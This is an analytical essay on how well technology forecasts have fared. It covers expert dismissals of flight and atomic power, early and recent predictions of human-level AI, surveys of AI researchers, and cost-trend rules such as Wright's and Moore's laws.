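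Yudkowsky uses the airplane and the reactor as evidence that even insiders lack a clear signal that a technology is near. He thinks that an expert who says "fifty years" often means only "I don't see how to do it", and can feel this just as strongly two years before the event as fifty years before. Outsiders are in an even worse position, because the people who know most determine when a technology arrives, while most experts judge its difficulty from their own, more ordinary knowledge. They also judge by present tools, yet Yudkowsky estimates that in machine learning one graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could barely manage about five years earlier.

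He claims that experts say much the same thing whether a technology is near or far off, so their confident denials are weak evidence either way. He doesn't claim that a denial means the technology is near, since people also said flight was decades away when it really was. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that experts call a technology remote in 95% of cases when it is far off and in 80% when it is near. Hearing them say so should raise our odds that it is far off by a factor of only about 1.2 (95 divided by 80). If they say it in just 10% of the near cases, the factor is 9.5, and their doubts are fairly strong evidence that it is far off. The airplane and the bomb show that the percentage for near cases is above zero, but not whether it is closer to 80 or to 10.

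The philosopher Toby Ord draws a more limited conclusion in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival. He accepts that confident denials from eminent scientists should make us sceptical of a technology, but thinks their record is too poor for us to bet our lives on them. This conclusion needs much less support from the two cases, because an error rate of even a few per cent is a reason to prepare if being wrong would be catastrophic.

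The blog Slate Star Codex uses the Rutherford and Wright examples to argue against an even more extreme position, that superintelligent AI has a one-in-a-million chance of arriving in the next century. It points out that someone entitled to that confidence could fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace* with similar predictions and be wrong at most once. A couple of genuine failures by leading experts are enough to make such confidence look absurd, but they don't show that a typical expert's "not soon" is worthless.

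### Were the forecasts as bad as they look?

Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, re-examined the examples that Yudkowsky and Ord both use. He agreed with much of their conclusions about risk, but thought the examples supported those conclusions less clearly than Yudkowsky and Ord implied. Much of his material came from Ord's footnotes. Several readers disputed his points in the comments, and he changed his mind on some of them.

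Ord writes in his main text that Szilard thought of the chain reaction the morning after Rutherford's speech. In a footnote, he adds that the exact timing and how much Szilard had worked out are disputed, and that the speech provoked Szilard's idea. Aird thought this link made Rutherford's error less startling, since the speech had prompted the discovery rather than happening to come just before one that was coming anyway. A commenter argued that the link made the case stronger, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the discovery, and because experts would be least reliable where they were most certain if confident dismissals tended to backfire. Aird largely conceded, but doubted that forecasts backfire systematically.

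The commenter is right that a forecast is no less wrong for having provoked its own refutation. The phrase "the very next morning" is misleading for another reason. Rutherford was talking about a source of power, and only an idea followed that quickly. Physicists took another five years to discover fission and nine to build a reactor. Slate Star Codex therefore goes too far in saying that Szilard figured out how to produce nuclear power less than a day later. Yudkowsky describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from fission, which nobody had yet discovered. Still, nine years is a short time to build something an authority has called moonshine.

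Ord's footnote also mentions a suggestion that Rutherford saw the danger of a weapon and deliberately hid it. Ord thinks his point would survive, because the public still couldn't have trusted the leading authority. Aird replies that the lesson would then apply mainly where experts have a motive to conceal. Both are right. If Rutherford was hiding the danger, his case would still show that public statements can mislead, but it would no longer be an example of an expert failing to foresee atomic power. Ord offers the idea only as a fascinating possibility, so it casts some doubt on the example but doesn't justify discarding it.

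The dispute over Fermi is more substantial. Aird points out that the ten per cent Fermi meant by "remote possibility" may have been a sound estimate, even though the phrase sounds like a blunder. We would need many more of Fermi's forecasts to tell whether he was poorly calibrated or just unlucky. On this reading, the main failure was in communication.

One reader answered that a badly communicated forecast is hardly better to listeners than a wrong one. If experts who privately think AGI has a 10% chance feel obliged to call it "remote", the public can't learn from them whether it is close. The same reader doubted that the AI experts who dismiss AGI would give a figure close to 10%. Aird agreed that most people take "remote" to mean far less than that, but noted that we can ask for a number, as Rabi did. Asking for a number would correct a misleading word but not a bad estimate, and might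 make a bad estimate more influential.

The reader's point is stronger for deciding how far to trust public remarks, and the way the anecdote was later retold supports it. The summary on 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* quotes "remote possibility" and then moves to the reactor without mentioning that Fermi had a figure in mind. Aird's point matters more for judging Fermi's foresight, because someone who gives an event a 10% chance has not ruled it out.

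Yudkowsky argues in a 2013 essay that Fermi's estimate of a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction was too low. He knows of no physical reason to have thought one improbable in 1939, and considers it the natural extrapolation from what physicists already knew. He suspects that Fermi was making a show of skepticism and would have given a smaller number if he had foreseen Rabi's reply.

This seems too harsh. Fermi explained that he doubted whether fission released neutrons, which nobody had yet measured. Even if it did, a chain reaction wasn't assured, because more than 99% of natural uranium is an isotope that cannot sustain one by itself. Uranium-235 is the only isotope found in nature in any quantity that can. We also can't treat the figure as a considered forecast in one argument and as something made up on the spot in another. Yudkowsky's later essay presents it as 90% confidence that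 a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. He adds that Fermi later put nuclear power fifty years away, if it was possible at all, but admits that he didn't keep the citation. That remark shouldn't count as evidence until someone finds a source.

If Fermi made a mistake, it was saying "Nuts!" about something to which he gave a one-in-ten chance. Rabi saw this at once. The mistake would be in how Fermi acted on the probability, so the episode supports Ord's advice about preparing for unlikely dangers better than it supports the claim that experts cannot estimate.

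The evidence for Wilbur Wright's forecast is even weaker. It rests on his recollection, seven years later, of a private remark to his brother. Aird suggests that Wright may have invented the story to make the achievement sound more remarkable, misremembered the remark, or spoken in frustration without meaning it as a forecast. A commenter objected that this was speculation and that Aird had found no factual error.

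Wright's other words give Aird some support. In a fuller version of the speech on the quotation site Quotewise, Wright says his failure as a prophet gave him such a shock that he has "avoided all predictions" ever since. But in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter dated 1 January of the same year, he stands by a prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve flight independently. So the speech was not a careful record of his forecasting. He may still have said "fifty years" in 1901, but if he had sincerely believed it, he would have had little reason to carry on, and he and Orville were back with a new glider the next year.

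Aird was also wary of the long lists of scientists who supposedly called flight impossible. He looked up the first and last quotations on one such list and found support only for the first. Newcomb's articles are public, dated and argued at length, so they don't have this problem and are a much better example than Wright's remark. However, Newcomb was an astronomer and had no part in building aircraft.

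Wright also recalls in the letter to Chanute that two years earlier three of his rivals in France, Archdeacon, Santos-Dumont and Ferber, had predicted that the French would surpass the brothers within three months, which they failed to do. The popular version of the story leaves out these optimists, but well-informed people in early aviation could be far too optimistic as well as far too pessimistic.

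Aird's last point concerns secrecy. Yudkowsky takes Hiroshima as a sign that AGI might arrive with little warning to anyone outside the project. Aird replied that the bomb was a military secret from early on, whereas in 2020 private laboratories led AI and were, if anything, too open. He also thought that more people knew a bomb was possible than Yudkowsky implied, since Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own nuclear weapons programmes and Soviet leaders knew about the German and American ones. But he said that this part rested on quick searches, and he granted that most Manhattan Project workers didn't know its purpose and that Harry Truman learned of the bomb only on becoming President.

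Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI Impacts' study of jumps, answered that what matters is how open the field will be when the decisive advances come. He expected it to be closed by then, so that only insiders would have advance warning, unless progress was slow enough for outsiders to follow the trend. Aird accepted that the comparison would become more apt once laboratories became more closed. The Wrights' case supports Kokotajlo's argument. Even without an army to enforce it, the secrecy they kept to protect their patent left much of the world in doubt for years about whether their airplane flew.

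One commenter objected more generally that a critic with so much freedom to find excuses could explain away almost any failed prediction, and that the cases Aird questioned are probably no worse than the average expert forecast of the twentieth century. Aird thought this a good point. It is a fair reason not to dismiss the cases, but it doesn't show how common such failures are, and neither do the examples, which Yudkowsky and Ord chose because they were failures. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power is still a clear error, as is Newcomb's case against flight, which Aird did not examine. Fermi's forecast was at worst a little low, and Wright's statement may not have been a forecast.

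### Ruling out one route

In the two clear errors, Rutherford and Newcomb each inferred from the failure of the methods he knew that the goal could not be reached. Rutherford was right that nobody would get useful power by firing particles at one nucleus after another, which was the method he knew. Newcomb was also right that steam engines and electric batteries were poor substitutes for a bird's muscles.

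The pseudonymous essayist Gwern treats this as a general bias in *Technology Forecasting*. A pessimist tends to picture a technology as a chain of necessary steps, find a weak link and declare the whole thing impossible. This is a sound way to criticise one design, but a goal fails only if every route to it fails, and engineers stuck on one step can often replace it, approximate it or redefine the problem so they don't need it. Gwern calls a goal "conjunctive" if every step has to work and "disjunctive" if any one of several ways will do.

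The difference in probability can be large. Suppose a route has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The route then has a 12.5% chance of success (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and a critic who considers only that route will call the technology unlikely. If there are six such routes and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.875 to the sixth power, or about 45%. The technology therefore has about a 55% chance of success, even though each proposal for building it is unlikely to work.

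In Gwern's example, a critic could truthfully have told the Wrights that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but people have since flown with propellers, jets, rockets and rotors, none of which resembles a bird's wing. The Manhattan Project applied the same reasoning when it simultaneously pursued several ways of obtaining uranium or plutonium for a bomb. Each method had critics who expected it to fail, but the project needed only one method to work. Similarly, someone who proved that vacuum tubes could not shrink much further would have been wrong to conclude that computers had stopped improving, because transistors replaced the tubes.

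Some pessimistic arguments pass this test. Gwern accepts an argument from physical law that covers every possible method, such as a proof that a goal would violate thermodynamics. He also accepts that some goals have a bottleneck that every route must pass through. As an example, he compares two ways of producing a human genome to a chosen design. Breeding embryos over many generations in the laboratory depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one workable procedure for that. Assembling the DNA directly is different because chemists have many competing methods for it. Gwern expects direct assembly to arrive first, although embryo breeding had a considerable head start.

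Fermi's doubt was closer to this legitimate kind. Every plan for a chain reaction in uranium required fission to release enough neutrons, and engineering could not have made up a shortfall. The many routes became available only after experiments had shown that fission released enough. Newcomb, by contrast, tried to consider every approach. He listed balloons, wings and even the control of gravity, but gave up on wings after considering too few engines and materials.

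Most of Gwern's examples are successes, which tends to obscure the argument's limits. The routes to a goal often share an obstacle, so their failures are not independent and the calculation above overestimates the chance of success. Somebody must also pay for the attempts, and the Manhattan Project could afford to try several methods at once because money was hardly a constraint. Human hibernation and inexpensive missile defence, two of the worst-graded forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list, were also goals that engineers could approach in more than one way, and neither arrived by 2000. Counting routes can show that it is premature to call a goal impossible, but not when the goal will be reached. Rutherford's critics in 1933 and Newcomb's in 1901 could not have used it to tell whether the wait would be two years or fifty.

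## How have past forecasts of AI itself turned out?

Newcomb and Rutherford were too pessimistic about technologies that were fairly close, but the best-known forecasts from the early years of AI were too optimistic. Several founders of the field expected machines to match people within a few decades. For his 2016 study of these forecasts, Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced many predictions to their original publications to see what the forecasters had claimed.

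### What the founders predicted

Simon made his chess forecast, which was thirty years too early, in a 1957 talk that he published with his colleague Allen Newell the following year. In the same talk he predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics would judge to have considerable aesthetic value. He also said that "in a visible future" the problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no date for this, but the ten-year forecasts beside it suggest he was thinking of decades at most.

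Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980, though other writers often date it to 1965. He doubts that Simon meant machines with full human intelligence, because Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

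This reading seems generous. Under comparative advantage, even if machines were better at every job, people would specialise in the work where the machines' lead was smallest. Simon himself separated what machines could do "technologically" from what people would still do "economically". The context makes his forecast about employment less extreme, but he was still wrong about what machines would be able to do.

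Marvin Minsky, another of the founders, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his own lifetime. He was 33 then and lived until 2016. By 1967 he was convinced that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved".

The boldest prediction attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article's author, Brad Darrach, made careless errors. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a Stanford robot as nearly ready to explore the Moon, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor. One of the robot's developers said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary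 or out of context.

The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which put his central date sixteen years later than in his 1962 forecast.

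### The doubters

Other researchers of the time were more careful. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He allowed fifteen years for people and computers to work closely together, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference at which the field took shape. In 1961 he said that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components performed functions that no single component did. This is a fair description of the neural networks behind modern AI, although they run as programs on ordinary digital hardware. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines smarter than people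 was a long way off, if it ever arose. Muehlhauser thinks Shannon's expectations look reasonable in hindsight, and that his reputation at the time was probably greater than Simon's or Minsky's.

The optimists also failed to persuade some of the people they argued with. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, who later founded Stanford's AI project, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that his picture of computing was static and almost completely false. Pierce, who admitted he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted". Minsky then offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. He also thought it possible, though he doubted it, that with more memory the 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Pierce asked how long they would have to wait, and whether he would live to see it. A 2015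 Samsung phone does arithmetic 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

The most substantial criticism came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in a 1965 RAND report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Historians disagree about whether he understood the field. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors, but after reading the report he found its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) chose the report as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and Muehlhauser counts them among those who think Dreyfus was right on many points. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Taken literally, these claims repeat Newcomb's mistake of ruling out a goal because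 one way of reaching it would not work.

### How widespread was the optimism?

The vast majority of early AI publications contain no prediction of when machines might match people. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about the subject than Simon and Minsky did. If so, published predictions make the field look more optimistic than it was.

The earliest survey gives a better idea of general opinion. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said it would take more than 50. No such machine existed by 2022, so nearly three in five respondents had answered too early, and those who said within 20 years were wrong by at least 30. Overoptimism therefore extended beyond a few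 famous people, although nearly three-quarters of respondents expected a longer wait than the 20 years Simon had allowed. The survey took place after some early disappointments, and researchers may have been more optimistic in the 1960s.

Muehlhauser also tried to imagine what he would have believed at the time. He thinks he might well have been swept up in the optimism if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the question and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. He thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce if he had spent more than 40 hours on it while advising a major funder. He admits he can't know this, since he already knew how the next fifty years went when he read Dreyfus.

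### Disappointment and a different kind of boom

Governments began withdrawing funding in the 1960s. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine had translated a general scientific text and that none was about to, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a critical report on AI, and because of it the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut its AI funding around the same time.

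People often call this period the first "AI winter", but historians don't agree on its dates or its severity. Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field throughout, describes the decade from about 1975 as "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. The histories do agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard general intelligence would be to achieve. McCarthy said in 1977 that it needed conceptual breakthroughs ("1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project") and would take between five and 500 years.

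In the early 1980s, investors became excited again, now about expert systems, which were programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. One such program configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser concludes that this boom was mainly about commercial products, not machines with human-level intelligence. Senior researchers were already warning against excessive hopes. At a 1984 panel, they introduced the term "AI winter" to describe what they feared would follow.

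A later search found only three predictions of when general AI would arrive that were published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extended the trend in computer power until it matched their estimate of the human brain's power. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, object that this kind of forecast is valid only if its author has shown that AI needs no new insights, and that forecasters often skip this step. They think people can predict the results of steady work and money fairly well, but not when a new idea will come. Mathematicians, for example, seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Still, Moravec at least tried to measure hardware, and Minsky's hopes for the IBM 704 suggest that the founders had erred by paying too little attention to it.

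### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala used a much larger collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

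Predictions of when AI will arrive have varied more than suggested by the common joke that it is always 15 to 25 years away. According to the joke, a forecaster who picks that range gets credit for working on something important and will have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). These are large shares for a ten-year band, and Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure weak evidence that experts favour it. But about two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the band, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common.

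They also tested the idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a revised version of the same collection, in which forecasters' ages had almost no correlation with how long they expected to wait for AI.

Armstrong and Sotala's most cited conclusion, that expert predictions look just like those of non-experts, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, and not whether the predictor was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

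Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. People working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27%, and everyone else in 13%. Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead. The data for each group are sparse, but the joke seems to fit people working on AGI and futurists much better than it fits AI researchers in general.

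The paper also found that the waiting times in current predictions resembled those in 15 predictions that had already failed, and suggested that the current ones might well suffer from the same biases. But a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed, so the failed group excludes any prediction that named a distant year. We should therefore expect mostly short waits in that group, whatever biases the forecasters had.

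The revised collection also gives limited support to the word "always". AI Impacts removed duplicates and survey results and added some missing predictions, which left 65. Forecasts made before and after 2000 predicted similar waits for AI, with a median of 30 years. However, most of the 65 were made within twenty years of one another, so the similarity is unsurprising. All six forecasts from before 1980 predicted waits shorter than the median. If each had been equally likely to fall above or below it, this would happen only once in 64 times, so the earliest forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones.

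Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of these 65 forecasts come from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled the collection had ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews. He therefore draws no strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

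### Surveys of researchers

People with exciting opinions are presumably more likely to publish them. Surveys avoid part of this bias because the organisers choose whom to ask. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, though the difference varied widely.

The table shows the year by which the median respondent, or the combined forecast, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI. The figures up to 2018 come from a review in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019). Organisers defined human-level AI differently. Grace and her colleagues asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

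| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | 170, over 40% of them from AGI groups | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | 2061 |
| Walsh, published 2018 | 301 experts in two groups | 2065 and 2061 |
| Walsh, published 2018 | 548 readers of an online article | 2039 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | about 740 AI researchers | 2060 |
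| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 |

Walsh's experts expected a much longer wait than his non-experts, which is further evidence that the two groups do not simply guess in the same way. None of the dates in the table has arrived, but the surveys by Grace and her colleagues also asked about narrower achievements, and the predicted dates for some of those have passed.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the 2016 survey on 32 of these milestones, using the state of AI in 2023. The researchers' forecasts at first appeared very accurate. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. Six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six were late. AI wrote simple sorting programs in 2021, five years ahead of the forecast, but by 2023 it had not matched people at folding laundry, which respondents had expected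 around 2021. The only result outside their 90% confidence range was that AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly different people. This time nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came late. The count makes the bias look more consistent than it was. Every median forecast was for 2024 or later, so anyone grading them in 2023 could find forecasts that were too pessimistic but not yet any that were too optimistic.

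Respondents had given each of eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of coming so early. If their probabilities had been sound, we would expect only about three of the 32 milestones ever to come that far ahead of schedule. ChatGPT achieved five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years. Three others had already happened when the survey went out, so respondents had failed to keep up with the field as much as they had failed to predict it. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027.

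Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a waiting time that sounded reasonable instead of calculating a date. If people say "six years" whenever a problem seems hard but not hopeless, their forecast will be accurate if the problem happens to be solved six years later, but far off if it is solved within months. The two surveys partly fit this account. Over the six years between them, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had given the same waiting time in both surveys, and not at all if they had kept to fixed dates and learned nothing new.

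The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 the median date for machines that could do every task better than people was 2061, but for every occupation it was 2138. Grace had intended these as two ways of asking the same question. The dates still differed in the 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They were 2047 and 2116, which were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. AI Impacts describes the fourteen months between those surveys, which included the release of ChatGPT, as eventful, so a single burst of news can evidently move the experts' combined forecast by more than a decade.

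Some forecasts can't be graded even when their date arrives. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed conference attendees in 2018, and the median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for and expected it to do 40% within five years and 60% within ten. The five-year forecast came due in 2023, but the starting figure was only an opinion, so there is no measured rise to compare with the forecast.

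### More recent forecasts

Specialist forecasters have done somewhat better than guesswork. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website that scores its users and gives more weight to those with good records. The site's combined forecasts beat a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened. The margin was 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI and 1.25 on all questions. AI may be harder to predict than other subjects, or the site's questions about it may be harder.

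Newer exercises try to give forecasters the incentive that Muehlhauser found missing from older ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier contests. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the organisers designed it to encourage accurate forecasts and written reasoning that helped others forecast more accurately.

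Even people known for expecting rapid progress have recently underestimated it. The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the group wrote that AI agents' programming ability had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. The group tracks the length of the tasks that agents can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's change raises the implied growth over a year from about four and a half times to eight times.

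Kokotajlo also lowered the bar for fully automated programming. He had thought an AI would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate, and now thinks one-year tasks would be enough. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, this change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months. However, the group was assessing its own recent estimates over a short period, and one quarter of strong progress in programming agents does not show whether the original scenario's dates were right.

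Forecasters have also overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades various people's predictions for that year, includes one from a pseudonymous forecaster who expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge. The best score it cites is 37.2%. Elon Musk said in 2025 that digital superintelligence might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure", which means by the end of 2026.

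### Early milestones and later dates

Forecasters can underestimate progress on particular tests and still have to postpone their dates for general AI. One reason is that general AI, as Grace and her colleagues define it, has to do every task, so its date depends on the last ability AI masters. If AI masters nine abilities sooner than expected and the tenth later, a forecaster will have been too pessimistic about most of the tests but too optimistic about general AI. For example, by 2023 AI could write the history essay but could not yet fold laundry as well as a person.

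An early success can also show that a test measured less than people had thought. Many early AI researchers believed that building a program that mastered chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. Someone who held that view in 1990 and expected a computer champion in 2010 would have been thirteen years too pessimistic about chess, because Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so they would have had good reason to expect general AI later than before.

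Forecast dates that move later as time passes can produce both errors at once. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers moved their forecast for the essay milestone from 2023 to 2025, but AI reached it in 2023. Forecasts for mathematics have been even less stable. In 2016, the median respondent expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and by 2022 the date had moved up to 2037. In the 2023 survey, VentureBeat reported, the expected wait was 22 years, which moves the date to about 2045.

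Recent forecasts mostly predict that general AI will arrive earlier than previous forecasts did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, finds this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, although some individuals have moved their dates later. Sarma and colleagues think the shift is stronger evidence because independent methods agree on it. But the methods may be less independent than they look, since the people using them all watched the same AI systems improve. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that too few forecasts in the field have known outcomes to measure how well calibrated they are.

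### Does past hype discredit present forecasts?

Every early prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed has failed, including those by leading experts. Some people argue that because AI was overhyped before, it must be overhyped now. AI's founders saw simple programs work and assumed that a useful thinking machine would follow from them. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", and people could easily repeat it.

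But the argument treats "AI forecasts" as one reference class, even though the errors have gone in both directions. The failures come mainly from predictions of general intelligence made before the mid-1970s. The boom of the 1980s was not about general intelligence, and researchers' forecasts in 2016 were too early about as often as they were too late. Applying the rule in 2022 would have pushed back the dates by which experts expected AI to write essays and answer questions, when those dates were already too late.

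That recent record doesn't show that today's dates for general AI are right either, because it covers only separate milestones and those dates haven't arrived yet. A more useful correction would depend on the source of the forecast. AI Impacts' comparison suggests adding several years to a date that someone has volunteered in public, but gives much less reason to add them to a survey median. This adjustment is rough, since in one of the seven comparisons, AGI researchers who were interviewed gave a median date two years earlier than the median in AGI researchers' public statements.

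## When can progress be predicted from its own trend?

Researchers who answer surveys about AI rely mostly on judgement. A forecaster can instead measure how fast a technology has been improving and assume it will keep improving at the same rate. Albright credited such trends for the successful computing forecasts in *The Year 2000*, but only in hindsight. A fairer test is to choose a rule first, apply it to many technologies using only the data available at the time, and measure how far off its forecasts were.

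### Two rules for falling costs

Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was growing along a regular curve, and the law now usually means a doubling about every two years. Researchers also use the name for a more general claim, that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage each year:

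C(t) = C(0) × (1 − r)<sup>t</sup>

Here C(0) is the cost today, r is the yearly rate of decline and t is the number of years. If a device costs $100 and r is 10%, it will cost $90 after one year, $81 after two and about $59 after five.

Wright's law is older. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, from the costs of building airplanes, that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

C(x) = C(1) × x<sup>−w</sup>

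Here x is cumulative production and w determines how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of x lowers the cost by the same percentage, a pattern known as an experience curve. If w is 0.32, the cost falls by about 20% per doubling. A device that costs $100 when the industry has made 1,000 of them will cost $80 at 2,000 and $64 at 4,000.

If solar panel costs follow Wright's law, a government can make panels cheaper sooner by buying more of them, but not if they follow Moore's law, under which costs simply fall with time. The usual explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by doing.

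In practice, the rules are hard to tell apart. If cumulative production of the device doubles every two years, a 20% fall per doubling is also a 20% fall every two years, or 10.6% a year, the kind of constant yearly fall that Moore's law describes. An earlier researcher, Sahal, had pointed out that the two laws coincide whenever production grows exponentially. Their predictions differ only if production's growth rate changes.

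### Which rule predicted best?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. They had 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each technology. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data from before some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

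Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did almost as well. A third rule, which attributes falling costs to the scale of annual production, did worse over short horizons. Adding explanatory variables to a model can improve its fit to past data but make its forecasts worse. A rule that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts had such large and erratic errors that the team dropped it from the comparison.

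Nagy and colleagues found that errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the most predictable. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which confirmed Sahal's point, so their data can't show whether making more of something causes its cost to fall. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount.

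Forecasters using Wright's law must also choose which production to count. A manufacturer of electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, may learn from every electrolyser built worldwide or only from those of the same type. *The structure of technological learning* shows that this choice can materially change cost forecasts even when the assumed fall in cost per doubling is the same.

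### How large should the error be?

A forecast of future cost is much more useful if it comes with a reliable estimate of its error. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived such an estimate for Moore's law and tested it on 53 technologies.

They work with the logarithm of cost, so equal percentage changes become equal steps. Their basic model is a random walk with drift, in which log cost changes each year by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The more traditional method fits a straight line to the past data and treats a bad year as a temporary departure from it. In a random walk, the next year starts from wherever the bad year ended, so shocks accumulate.

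To forecast h years ahead, the forecaster averages the last n yearly changes, multiplies the average by h and adds the result to today's log cost. This can go wrong in two ways. The first is that new shocks will arrive. If the yearly shocks are independent and each has variance K², their total over h years has variance hK². The second is that the forecaster has only estimated the drift. The average of n changes has variance K²/n, and projecting it h years ahead multiplies the error by h and its variance by h². Adding the two parts gives

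error variance = K² × (h + h²/n)

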